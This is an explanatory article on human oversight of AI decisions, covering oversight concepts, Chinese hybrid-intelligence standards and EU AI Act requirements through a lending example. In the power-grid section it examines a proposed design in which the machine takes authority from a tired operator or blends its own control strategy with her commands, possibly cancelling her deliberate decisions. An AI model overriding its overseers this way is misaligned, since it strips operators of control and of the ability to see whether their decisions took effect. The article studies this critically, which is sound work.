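# Human control of AI decisions: what standards require, how oversight is carried out, and whether it works

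## What it means for a person to control an AI decision

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor an AI system and are able to understand it, intervene in it and stop it. Laws and technical standards increasingly require this oversight when a system's output affects someone's credit, job, medical treatment or safety. The hope is that a person will notice the system's mistakes and that someone will remain answerable for the result. Engineering psychologists studied people who supervise machines long before modern AI. Lawyers and philosophers now study the subject too, largely because "control" over a machine's decision is hard to define.

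A loan officer at a bank sees the recommendation "reject" on her screen. Software has computed the applicant's probability of default from income, debts and payment history. The officer can accept the recommendation or enter a different decision. She accepts, and the bank sends a refusal. She took the last step and the file carries her name, but this doesn't show that she controlled the outcome, because the record would be the same whether she studied the case and agreed or clicked without reading. Whether she had control depends on whether the bank would have paid out the loan if she had approved it, and whether she would have noticed a wrong recommendation and decided differently.

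### In, on and out of the loop

The most common terms describe a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, reaches a decision and acts. With a human in the loop, a decision takes effect only after a person has acted on it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene. The loan officer is in the loop. A supervisor who watched the software send refusals by itself and could stop it would be on the loop.

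These terms came into wide use in the debate about autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity* used them to sort robotic weapons into those that need a human command before they deliver force, those that only allow a human to override them, and those that involve no human at all. The US Defense Department instead used the term "autonomous weapon system" for weapons with a supervising human as well as weapons without one, as Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out.

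Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as "fully autonomous" because the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. A loop label describes where a person stands in a process, but not how much the person can know or do there. For example, a loan officer who has fifteen seconds per file is still in the loop. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, grants that the vocabulary has appeal as a simplified picture of how people relate to automated processes, but argues that the Defense Department should aim for meaningful human control instead.

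### Levels and stages of automation

The engineers Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a finer scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which reviewed how people operate remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms, and how the operator's role changes with the degree of automation. Their scale has ten levels and treats automation as a matter of degree. The table below follows the version reproduced in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), with an invented lending example at each level.

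| Level | What the computer does | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The officer works from a paper file |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | The screen lists every possible decision and loan term |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows three |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen shows "reject"; the officer writes the letter |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The refusal goes out when the officer clicks "accept" |
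| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The refusal goes out at five o'clock unless the officer stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The officer receives a notice of each refusal |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The officer can look the refusal up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program selects the case | The officer hears only of cases that the software flags |
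| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | The officer has no part in it |

The opening case is at level 5. Between levels 5 and 6, a human in the loop becomes a human on the loop because the default changes. If the officer is away from her desk, the refusal goes through at level 6 but not at level 5. Levels 7 to 9 count as on the loop only if she can still reverse or halt what the software has done, which the scale does not specify.

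Shneiderman (2020) proposed treating the level of automation and the level of human control as separate dimensions and designing systems to be high on both. A single scale, by contrast, implies that the person loses whatever control the machine gains. Lending software could, for instance, do all the calculation but let the loan officer correct a wrong income figure, rerun the score and see which facts affect it most. She would then have more control than a colleague with a paper file and a calculator. Shneiderman expects such designs to be more reliable and safer, but each system would need to be tested to see whether it achieves this.

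*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) corrected a different weakness of the scale by dividing a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. At the bank, the software gathers the records and computes the default probability with no human help, so acquisition and analysis are highly automated. Choosing is much less automated, since the officer has to accept or replace a suggestion. Carrying out the decision is automatic once she clicks. Lending could also be truthfully described as partly automated at a bank with the reverse pattern, where an officer interviews the applicant and enters the facts by hand, the software applies a fixed cut-off to them, and a clerk posts the letter.

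A person can also make the choice and still have little control over it, because the earlier stages determine what information she has. Suppose the applicant missed two payments while in hospital, and the software imports the missed payments but not the explanation. The officer is free to choose, but she doesn't see the fact that might have changed her mind. A rule that requires a person to make the choice protects less than it seems to if nobody examines the earlier stages.

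### Meaningful human control

The weapons debate produced a second idea, meant to capture what the idea of a human in the loop left out. Campaigners, above all the British organisation Article 36, argued that weapons must remain under "meaningful human control", meaning that people, not computers, should control the relevant decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Many states and scholars took up the principle, but lawmakers and engineers could not derive much from it without a detailed account of its meaning. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

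Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being present is not enough for control, because a person may be able to influence one part of a process but not a more important part, or may have too little information to do more than press a button when a light comes on. Making a causal contribution is not enough either if the person cannot respond properly under the circumstances or does not understand what the system can do. Their own account adapts a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action when the mental process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend that process to include machines and arrive at two necessary conditions for human control.

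The **tracking** condition requires the whole decision-making system, people and machines together, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If the morally relevant facts were different, the system's behaviour should differ accordingly. One example of failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies, apparently without error, by checking for snow in the background. In lending, if a bank's reason for refusing people is that they could not repay, a change in an applicant's ability to repay should be able to change the decision, but a change in something the bank has no reason to care about should not. A model that has learned to refuse applicants from a particular neighbourhood may perform well on past loans and still fail this condition.

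The **tracing** condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders carry the responsibility, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody is in control, because no one person has both kinds of understanding. The same problem could easily arise at a bank if its data scientists know that the model is unreliable for self-employed applicants but trust the officers to catch those cases, while the officers know that they answer for each decision but believe that the model handles those applicants well.

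A person can have meaningful human control over a bad decision under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both conditions, and is culpable because of it. The conditions also don't require anyone to act close to the moment of decision, though scholars of autonomous weapons disagree about whether control requires this. Peter Asaro insists that an operator must make a near-time decision to start each attack, whereas Mark Roorda thinks it can be enough that commanders followed a proper targeting procedure before deployment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle, but doubt that commanders understand such weapons well enough in practice. On their account, a bank could have meaningful human control over fully automated lending, and could lack it even with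 loan officers involved in every decision. Someone who thinks each applicant is owed the judgement of a person who has looked at the case will find this account too permissive, and the two conditions don't address that objection.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole arrangement of people and machines. A bank that has to appoint an overseer for an AI system also needs to know what that person must have. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

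- **Causal power.** The overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. What this takes varies: a factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report problems to its supplier. A "pseudo-option", such as a broken stop button or an objection that colleagues ignore by default, does not count.
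- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the situation: what the system is doing, what the risks are, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can remove this ability, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's attention drifts.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risks while giving other interests due weight. An admissions overseer who marks down highly ranked applicants because of their race has plenty of power and knowledge, and the oversight still fails.

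Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as meeting the first three conditions, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has the right intentions. If the bank denies its officer the power, the knowledge or the conditions for paying attention, it therefore cannot fairly hold her responsible for the bad loans and wrongful refusals that follow.

A person can act very quickly and still be in control. Sterz and colleagues count a worker who hits the stop button milliseconds before a robot injures someone as exercising self-control. Unlike the operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on, this worker sees the danger and knows what the button will do.

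Ordinary working arrangements can weaken several conditions at once. Time pressure reduces epistemic access and, if the window for an override is short enough, causal power. An officer who must file a report after every override may stop overriding when she cannot easily explain her doubts. Intentions are the hardest condition to engineer, though *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

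The four conditions come from conceptual argument, not an experiment, and they rely on the vague terms "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness because a robot cell and an admissions office need different things. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree but don't specify how much is enough. The list therefore helps to diagnose a failing arrangement, but it doesn't set a minimum standard for an effective one.

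### Presence, authority, influence and improvement

People often conflate four claims about human control, each of which needs its own evidence: that a person is present, that her decision would prevail over the AI's, that she changes outcomes, and that she improves them.

The loan officer's presence is the easiest to establish. The bank's procedure requires her click, and the log contains it.

Authority means that her decision stands when it differs from the recommendation. The written policy is weak evidence of this. A better test is whether the money goes out when she approves a case the software recommended rejecting, or a manager sends the file back until she agrees with the software. People seem to notice whether they have this authority. In the drone-crash experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected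 to the crash than those who had one. These results describe how participants felt, not what they knew or could do, but they suggest that someone who is present without authority may also come to feel less responsible.

The officer has influence if some outcomes are different because of her. If she handles 1,000 applications and overrides the software in 40, her visible influence is 4 per cent of decisions. Her actual influence may be higher, because she may also correct a mistyped income before the software computes its score, which the log would not show as an override. An officer with full authority may have no influence. Zero overrides could mean that all the recommendations were sound, or that she followed bad ones out of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when available evidence shows that it is wrong.

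An officer can influence decisions without improving them. If 15 of the 40 overrides corrected a wrong recommendation and 25 replaced a right one, the officer left the bank with ten more errors than the software alone would have made. Gao and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which combinations of people and AI did not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone. The combinations showed gains in creating content, but less so in making decisions. This benchmark is demanding, since an officer using the software can be more accurate than she would be alone and still less accurate than the software alone. But it is the appropriate benchmark if the bank justifies keeping the officer on the grounds that she makes decisions more accurate.

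Limiting a person's choices can even improve results. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that compute a short list of answers, with a chosen probability that the list contains the correct one. A person decides only when the list has more than one entry. For certain tasks, accuracy was higher when people had to choose from the list than when they could choose freely. Restricting the officer this way would reduce her authority and might improve lending decisions. A bank that keeps her for other reasons, such as giving applicants someone who can hear an objection, may reasonably accept some loss of accuracy, but it should then stop describing her as a check on errors.

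Improvement is also hard to observe in lending. If the officer overrides a "reject" and grants the loan, the bank eventually learns whether the customer repays, but if she overrides an "approve" and refuses the loan, it never learns whether that customer would have repaid. To find out, the bank would have to grant some of the loans that she would have refused.

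## What China's standards for human-machine hybrid intelligence ask for

Chinese policy on decisions that people and AI make together assumes that the combination can do better than either alone. Policy documents and researchers call such systems human-machine hybrid augmented intelligence. *Human–Machine Hybrid Augmented Intelligence* (2026), a book chapter from Xi'an Jiaotong University and Zhejiang University, defines the term as the integration of human intelligence into a machine to form a collaborative system stronger than the human or the machine alone. Testing would still have to show that a real system is stronger, and the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues gives reason to doubt that it would be.

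Human-machine hybrid intelligence is now a heading in China's plan for AI standards, the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System*, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and three other government bodies issued in June 2024. Under this heading, the guidelines list the kinds of standards China intends to write, but they do not specify how much human control a system must have.

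### From a research paper to a standards heading

Zheng Nanning and colleagues set out the concept and distinguished two forms of it in *Hybrid-augmented intelligence* (2017), five months before it became national policy. In the human-in-the-loop form, a person takes part while the system works. *Framework and Key Technologies of Human-machine Hybrid-augmented Intelligence System* (Fan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) summarises how this works. The system's confidence in its output determines whether a person adjusts it, and the adjustment feeds back into the system. In the other form, based on cognitive computing, engineers build models of human thinking into the machine.

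At the bank from the previous section, the human-in-the-loop form of the software would send the loan officer the applications it had low confidence about. The cognitive form would imitate how an experienced officer reasons about an applicant's circumstances, and might decide every case without her. Both would count as hybrid augmented intelligence, so a buyer can't tell from the label whether a person takes part in the decision. The human-in-the-loop form also depends on the software having low confidence in the cases it would get wrong, because the officer never sees the ones it decides with high confidence.

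In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, included human-machine hybrid intelligence in its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The English version, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), calls it "hybrid enhanced intelligence" and has entries for it under basic theories, key technologies and supporting platforms. The theory entry covers research in which "the human is in the loop", cooperation between brains and machines, causal reasoning and ways for a system's knowledge to evolve. The technology entry includes driving shared between person and machine. The platforms include "human-in-the-loop" driving systems and systems to support the safe operation of nuclear power plants.

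The stated aim of this research was intelligence whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", so the person in the loop was part of a method for building more capable machines. The plan also called for AI development as a whole to be safe, reliable and controllable, and Fan and colleagues argue that driving and power systems need human supervision because a machine's limitations can lead to risky decisions or loss of control. But a developer who includes a person to improve performance, rather than to make sure someone can stop the machine, has a reason to remove that person once the machine performs better alone.

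The first national guidelines for AI standards, the Standardization Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2020), had an entry for "human-computer interaction" but no heading for hybrid intelligence. The entry had three parts: intelligent perception, such as eye tracking; dynamic recognition, such as reading gestures; and multimodal interaction, such as speech and brain-computer interfaces.

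The new heading appeared in January 2024, when MIIT opened a draft of its guidelines for two weeks of public comment. The first sentence under the heading closely follows the 2020 description of human-computer interaction. Brain-computer interfaces and dynamic recognition also carried over from 2020, while the items on evolving knowledge and on shared perception and decisions resemble the 2017 research topics. MIIT omitted the Standardization Administration of China's 2020 aim of ensuring that modes of interaction have "high reliability and security". The June text kept the draft's list of items unchanged.

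### The items on the list

The two-sentence entry in the final guidelines covers multi-channel, multimodal and multidimensional "interaction pathways, modes, methods, and technical requirements" and names six kinds of standards. MIIT does not define these kinds, so the explanations here draw on the 2020 guidelines where they help and otherwise on the terms' usual technical meanings. The bank examples are invented.

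- **Interaction pathways and methods** are the ways in which information passes between person and machine, including speech, gesture and touch as well as keyboard and screen. A standard could specify, for instance, how a machine confirms a spoken command before it acts.
- **Brain-computer interfaces** record brain activity and turn it into input for a computer. The 2020 guidelines treated them as one more channel of interaction, alongside speech.
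- **Online knowledge evolution** means that a system updates what it knows while in use. Lending software might add a rule about seasonal workers after officers had corrected its treatment of them many times.
- **Dynamic self-adaptation** is a system's change of its own behaviour during use, in response to data, users or conditions.
- **Dynamic recognition** sounds like the detection of changing hazards, but in the 2020 guidelines it means recognising facial expressions, gestures and handwriting.
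- **Coordinated perception** means that person and machine build a shared picture of the situation from what each can sense or knows. The software knows that an applicant missed two payments, the officer learns that he was in hospital, and both facts enter the assessment.
- **Coordinated decision-making and control** means that person and machine share in choosing an action and carrying it out.

The English translation uses "human-machine" in the heading and "human-computer" in the last two items, but the Chinese original, *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南* (2024), uses the same word, *renji* (人机), in all three places.

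Dynamic self-adaptation is harder to define because the Chinese term does not specify what adapts. Software adapts itself when it enlarges the text for an officer who keeps zooming in, and also when it lowers its threshold for refusing a loan after a month of defaults. Only the second changes who gets credit, so a standard on self-adaptation would have to distinguish such cases to be of much use to an overseer.

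Two of the items, online knowledge evolution and dynamic self-adaptation, could also work against the others, including coordinated decision-making. An officer learns over time where the software tends to go wrong, which is part of what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. If the software's knowledge or behaviour changes, some of what she has learned goes out of date. The guidelines don't mention this problem, and the standards themselves would need to address it.

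### A plan for standards, filed under technology

The 2024 guidelines are a plan for standards that others will write. The entry on hybrid intelligence contains no requirements for a company to comply with. It does not require any decision to wait for a person, establish a right to override the machine, set a time limit for the machine to hand over control, or include a test of whether the person can take control. Levels 5 and 9 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale could both fall under coordinated decision-making and control, although the loan officer approves every refusal at level 5 and hears only about selected cases at level 9.

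MIIT's plan divides AI standards into seven groups and puts hybrid intelligence under key technologies, between biometric recognition and intelligent agents, rather than in the separate group for safety and governance. The safety standards in that separate group cover areas such as data and model security, testing and content labelling. Its governance standards cover robustness, traceability, fairness, explainability and ethical review.

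The standards on how a person and a machine share a decision therefore come from the part of the plan meant to promote innovation and the use of AI. This doesn't exempt hybrid systems from safety rules, because the safety and governance group covers AI products in general. Human oversight and override are not among that group's examples, but a standard on ethical review or product safety could still include requirements for them.

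Relevant standards may also appear under other headings. The entry on intelligent agents includes human-computer collaboration and autonomous operation, and the entry on smart vehicles includes decision-making and control.

### Which standards exist so far

A Chinese-language web search found no national or industry standard issued or begun under the hybrid-intelligence heading. The search did not cover China's national standards database, so a company with legal obligations in China would need to check there before concluding that none exists. The work plans of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) are also worth checking, because *2025年第三批行业标准制修订计划* (2025), the draft plan for that year's third batch of industry standards, has a chapter on AI.

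The guidelines set a target of more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026. The target covers the whole field of AI, from chips to smart farming, so China could meet it without issuing any standards on hybrid intelligence.

A search also found no newer national edition of the guidelines. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published MIIT's guidelines in English, had seen no 2025 edition by October 2025, and a later search for a 2026 edition returned only the 2024 text. *Zhejiang issues AI standardization guide* (2026) reports on a guide labelled "2026 edition", but that guide is provincial and sets out Zhejiang's own plans up to 2027.

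The clearest recent Chinese statement on human control comes from a different programme. In May 2026 the national committee for cybersecurity standards released its *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0*. *Guideline calls for human-centric AI* (Jiang and Shi, 2026) reports that the guidelines call for human control, emergency response and intervention at key stages, and for people to keep the ability to judge, supervise and correct in key processes. This is much closer to human oversight than anything in the 2024 entry. But the committee describes the document as principle-based and for reference, so it does not bind developers. China also plans a separate, mandatory standard on AI agents.

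The closest projects on shared work between people and machines are international. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Framework for human-machine teaming*, begun in April 2025, is to provide concepts and definitions for the relationships between people and machines that solve problems together. It would supply vocabulary that the Chinese entry lacks. The German standards institute DIN lists the project as a committee draft. A companion project, ISO/IEC's *Requirements and guidance for the organizational implementation of human-machine teaming*, is also under development and would set requirements for organisations that develop, produce or use AI.

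### Two layers and three ways to decide

No standard defines coordination, so the best guide to its technical meaning is the work of Chinese researchers who design such systems. *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field and proposes a general architecture with two layers, which correspond closely to the guidelines' coordinated perception and coordinated decision-making.

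The lower layer produces situational awareness, an understanding of what is happening and what it means. To do this, the system takes in data such as images, sound and text, combines them, and analyses the situation they describe. The upper layer makes the decision in one of three modes.

| Mode | When Li and colleagues would use it | An invented example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Human-led | Uncertainty is high and the problem is open-ended | A new kind of business applies, and the officer decides with the software's help |
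| Machine-led | Uncertainty is lower | The software decides on small, routine loans |
| Joint | Human and machine strengths complement each other | The software estimates the risk, the officer assesses the business plan, and the decision draws on both equally |

The machine-led mode is called "hybrid" because designers build a model of human thinking into an automated process. Zheng and colleagues described this cognitive form in 2017, and it need not involve a person in each decision. However, Li and colleagues hold that these systems cannot yet operate independently where safety is critical, because trust between people and machines is imperfect and ethical constraints apply.

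The architecture does not specify who or what chooses the mode, although that choice affects how much control the officer has. If the software estimates how uncertain each case is, its estimates determine when the officer leads. If it wrongly classifies a case as routine, the case goes to the machine-led mode, where she has the least chance to notice the mistake. The bank could reduce this risk by fixing some assignments in advance, for example by sending every application from a new kind of business to an officer, whatever the software's estimate.

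Li and colleagues expect fusion systems to decide more accurately, to make their decisions easier to explain and to cope better with unfamiliar conditions. They also say the field is in its infancy and has no unified theory, and they list dynamic task allocation among the problems still to solve. In *迈向人机共生时代* ("Towards an era of human-machine symbiosis"), a psychology review, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also list the allocation of decision power as an open problem. The machine can have too much power or too little, and people can trust it too much or too little. Researchers have not settled how to divide tasks and decisions between people and machines, which is the part of coordination that matters most for human control, so it may be hard to standardise soon.

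### From sensor to command in a power grid

Fan and colleagues, most of them at the China Electric Power Research Institute, apply the concept to the control room of a large power grid. Operators there send instructions to power stations and other equipment to balance supply and demand and to keep lines and equipment within their limits. Fan and colleagues call today's practice "human-dominated, machine-followed" and want machines to do more, because wind and solar power make the grid harder to predict and operators under pressure make mistakes. Their paper presents an early design without a trial of the complete system, so it shows what coordination could consist of but not whether it works.

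The design has two control loops. The inner loop contains automatic protection, which responds to the grid's condition faster than people could, and operators have little part in it. Operators and machines decide together only in the outer loop. Suppose the wind drops one evening and power flowing in from elsewhere begins to overload a transmission line. The outer loop would work as follows.

1. **Sensing.** The dispatching system collects measurements from the grid and the status of its equipment, and shows them to the operator.
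2. **Simulation.** A digital twin, which is a simulated copy of the grid that runs on its real data, calculates what will happen to the line. The twin cannot control the grid directly.
3. **Prediction.** An AI system draws on trained models, on a store of operating rules and fault plans, and on outside information such as the weather. It passes its results to the operator and to the dispatching system.
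4. **Division.** The task splits into subtasks, such as forecasting demand and choosing which power station should change its output. Each goes either to the machine alone or to machine and operator together.
5. **Machine subtasks.** A performance score for the model determines what happens to its result. Above a threshold, the result goes straight into the next subtask. Below it, either the model undergoes retraining or a person intervenes, depending on how urgent the subtask is.
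6. **Shared subtasks.** Operator and machine reach a joint decision, which also feeds into the next subtask.
7. **Command.** When the subtasks are complete, an instruction goes out to the equipment, for example to a generator.

The operator is in the loop for the shared subtasks and, at most, on the loop for the rest. Step 5 has the largest effect on her control. When she helps choose a power station, she may be relying on a demand forecast that passed the threshold without her approval. Passing the threshold also does not show that tonight's forecast is right, because measures such as accuracy and precision describe how well a model does over many cases. Fan and colleagues point out that grids produce little data on faults because they mostly run in normal conditions, and they propose adding simulated and artificially generated examples. The score would then depend partly on how realistic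 those examples are, especially in emergencies, when an error does the most harm.

In this design, the AI system learns in an office network, and updated models reach the network that controls the grid only through a physical isolation device. Fan and colleagues include the device for security, but it could also help the people responsible for the grid keep control of the AI system as it changes. A grid company could block each update until someone had tested and approved it.

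#### Dividing the work by formula

For step 4, Fan and colleagues propose to treat the division of work as an optimisation problem. In slightly simplified notation, the system chooses a value $x_i$ for each subtask $i$, where 1 gives the subtask to the machine and 0 gives it to machine and operator together, so as to minimise

$$\sum_j \alpha_j \sum_i \left[ g_j(M_i)\,x_i + h_j(H_i, M_i)\,(1 - x_i) \right]$$

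$M_i$ and $H_i$ stand for the machine's and the operator's capability at the subtask. Each $j$ is a goal, such as low cost, low risk or little participation by the operator. The functions $g_j$ and $h_j$ measure how badly each arrangement does on that goal, and the weights $\alpha_j$, which add up to 1, represent how much each goal matters. The values of $M_i$ and $H_i$ must also stay within acceptable limits.

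Because no term links one subtask to another, each subtask goes to the arrangement with the lower weighted total. In an invented example, the machine alone scores 0 for operator participation and 0.6 for risk on a subtask, while the shared arrangement scores 0.4 and 0.1. With equal weights, the machine's total is 0.30 and the shared total is 0.25, so the operator takes part. If the grid company changes only the weights, to 0.7 for participation and 0.3 for risk, the machine's total becomes 0.18 and the shared total 0.31, so the machine gets the subtask.

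Whoever sets the weights therefore decides how much human control there is. Fan and colleagues name minimal participation by the operator as one possible goal. If it were the only goal, the formula would give her a subtask only where sharing it took none of her time. The formula also has no value for a subtask she carries out alone. A company that wants a person involved in every decision to cut off customers, for example, would have to add that as a fixed condition.

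#### Sharing authority over the command

Fan and colleagues describe three patterns for decisions that the operator and machine share. These patterns specify how authority moves during operation, which Li and colleagues' three modes do not.

In the first pattern, authority switches between the operator and the machine. The operator takes over in an emergency or when something improbable happens. The machine prompts her to take over when it has an internal fault or the task exceeds its abilities. It can take over from her when it can handle the task alone or when she is tired. To make this possible, the AI system receives physiological information about the operator and an assessment of her abilities, and its behavioural model may use her eye movements, spoken commands and past actions.

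There is good reason to let the machine take over from an exhausted operator, who lacks the self-control that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer. But this reverses the usual relationship, in which the person watches the machine and can override it. Fan and colleagues don't specify how tired the operator must be, whether she can refuse or who checks whether the machine has assessed her correctly. If the sensors mistake intense concentration for fatigue, she could lose control just when she is using it best. A usable standard would need rules for such a transfer of control, a subject that the international specification ISO/IEC TS 8200 addresses.

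In the second pattern, which is the closest to present practice, the machine analyzes what operators do, turns their experience into knowledge and offers suggestions. The operator remains in charge, though her decisions may still come to follow the machine's advice.

In the third pattern, the operator and the machine act on the grid at the same time. The machine calculates the control strategy it considers best, predicts what the operator will do and combines the two so that the result comes close to its own target. Fan and colleagues present this as a way to correct the operator's actions and limit the harm from "unknown random human behavior". It could prevent a slip, such as a mistyped value, but it could also cancel a deliberate decision by an operator who knows something the machine does not, for example that a repair crew is working on the line. To tell whether her decision took effect,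 she would need to see both the instruction she gave and the one that reached the equipment.

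## What European law and international standards require of human oversight

The European Union passed a law first and then turned to standards bodies for the technical detail, whereas China's guidelines list kinds of standards for other bodies to write. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems, but the standard that should explain how to fulfil this duty is still a draft.

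The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists credit scoring, CV-sorting software, exam scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery among high-risk uses. The bank's lending software is therefore high-risk, however much the loan officer does, because human involvement does not affect the classification under the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to a law firm's summary, Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, this is because a person's involvement cannot change the system's purpose or the area in which it is used.

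The Act divides the duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses it. If the bank buys its lending software, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) warns that an organisation can become a provider by putting its own branding on another company's high-risk system. A bank that did this would take on the provider's design duties in addition to its own duties as deployer.

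### How the law and the standards fit together

The AI Act sets out what a system must achieve, mostly in general terms. At the Commission's request, European standards bodies then write "harmonised" standards with more specific requirements. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, authorities presume that a system conforming to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"), though they can rebut this with evidence. Using the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use it has to show in another way that its system complies.

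The presumption covers only what the standard covers. Meeting a standard for the design of lending software would not show that the bank had picked a competent officer to oversee the software.

The standards are late. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, with updates to October 2026) reports that the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, and that the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on providers' quality management, came out in October 2026, while the others were still in development.

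CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to save time by letting a draft that passes its public enquiry skip the usual formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* adds that comments from the enquiry will then be held for the next version. A first edition could therefore be published with weaknesses that commenters had already pointed out.

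### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns the design of high-risk systems, so its requirements apply mainly to the provider. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), reproduces the article in a non-binding guide and suggests measures for each of its paragraphs.

**Paragraph 1** requires a design, including suitable interface tools, that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. It doesn't define "effectively" or require a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop can satisfy it.

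Under **paragraph 2**, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This covers normal use and misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, and especially risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied. A loan officer serves this aim if she catches discriminatory refusals, but not if she only saves the bank from bad loans.

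Under **paragraph 3**, the measures depend on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. AESIA reads this more simply, with the provider supplying the measures and the deployer implementing them, but the wording also allows the provider to build in all the measures.

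**Paragraph 4** lists five things the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". At the bank, these could mean the following.

- **(a) Understand and monitor.** The officer knows that the model is unreliable for self-employed applicants and can see when its refusals suddenly double.
- **(b) Remain aware of automation bias.** She keeps in mind that she is prone to it herself.
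- **(c) Interpret the output.** She knows whether a score of 0.3 is a probability of default or a rank among applicants.
- **(d) Decline, disregard, override or reverse.** She can leave the software out of a case, or replace or undo its result.
- **(e) Intervene or stop.** She can halt the software through a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for human oversight. Points (d) and (e) of Article 14 give the overseer causal power, and points (a) to (c) help with epistemic access. Causal power is not enough without epistemic access, so AESIA overstates the role of (d) and (e) when it holds that they determine the level of human oversight absolutely. Article 14 contains little on the other two conditions. It does not limit how many files the officer handles in an hour or address her motives.

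Point (b) is also modest, since it requires only awareness of the bias. *Toward a Standards Framework for Hybrid Intelligence Governance* (Alibašić, 2026) cites research by Goddard and colleagues in which awareness was not enough to counteract the bias. AESIA suggests a stronger measure, a "forced error mode" that deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether overseers trust the system too much.

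Paragraph 5 adds a two-person check for remote biometric identification, such as software that searches a database for a face captured by a street camera. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Under Recital 73 of the EU AI Act, these people may work for the same organisation or different ones, and one of them may be the person operating the system. It can also be enough under the recital for the system's logs to record both verifications automatically.

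The second person catches more errors if the two reviewers judge independently. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in five. If they judge independently, both will confirm only one in 25. If the second always agrees with the first, both will confirm one in five. The log will show two confirmations for each of these errors, whether or not the second reviewer judged independently.

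The check is not required in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception matters because a false match in these fields can lead to arrest or detention.

Recital 73 also describes built-in constraints that the system itself cannot override, to be used where appropriate. Article 14 does not spell out this safeguard. Lending software that changes its own behaviour could, for example, have a refusal threshold that only a named employee can alter. Recitals help courts and authorities interpret the Act but do not create duties by themselves.

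### What the deployer must do under Article 26

A well-designed system is little use if its overseer lacks time or authority, so Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions for use. Otherwise, the Act leaves it free to organise staff and resources when implementing the provider's oversight measures. A bank, for example, can decide whether one officer handles 20 files a day or 200, as long as it can justify the oversight as competent and supported.

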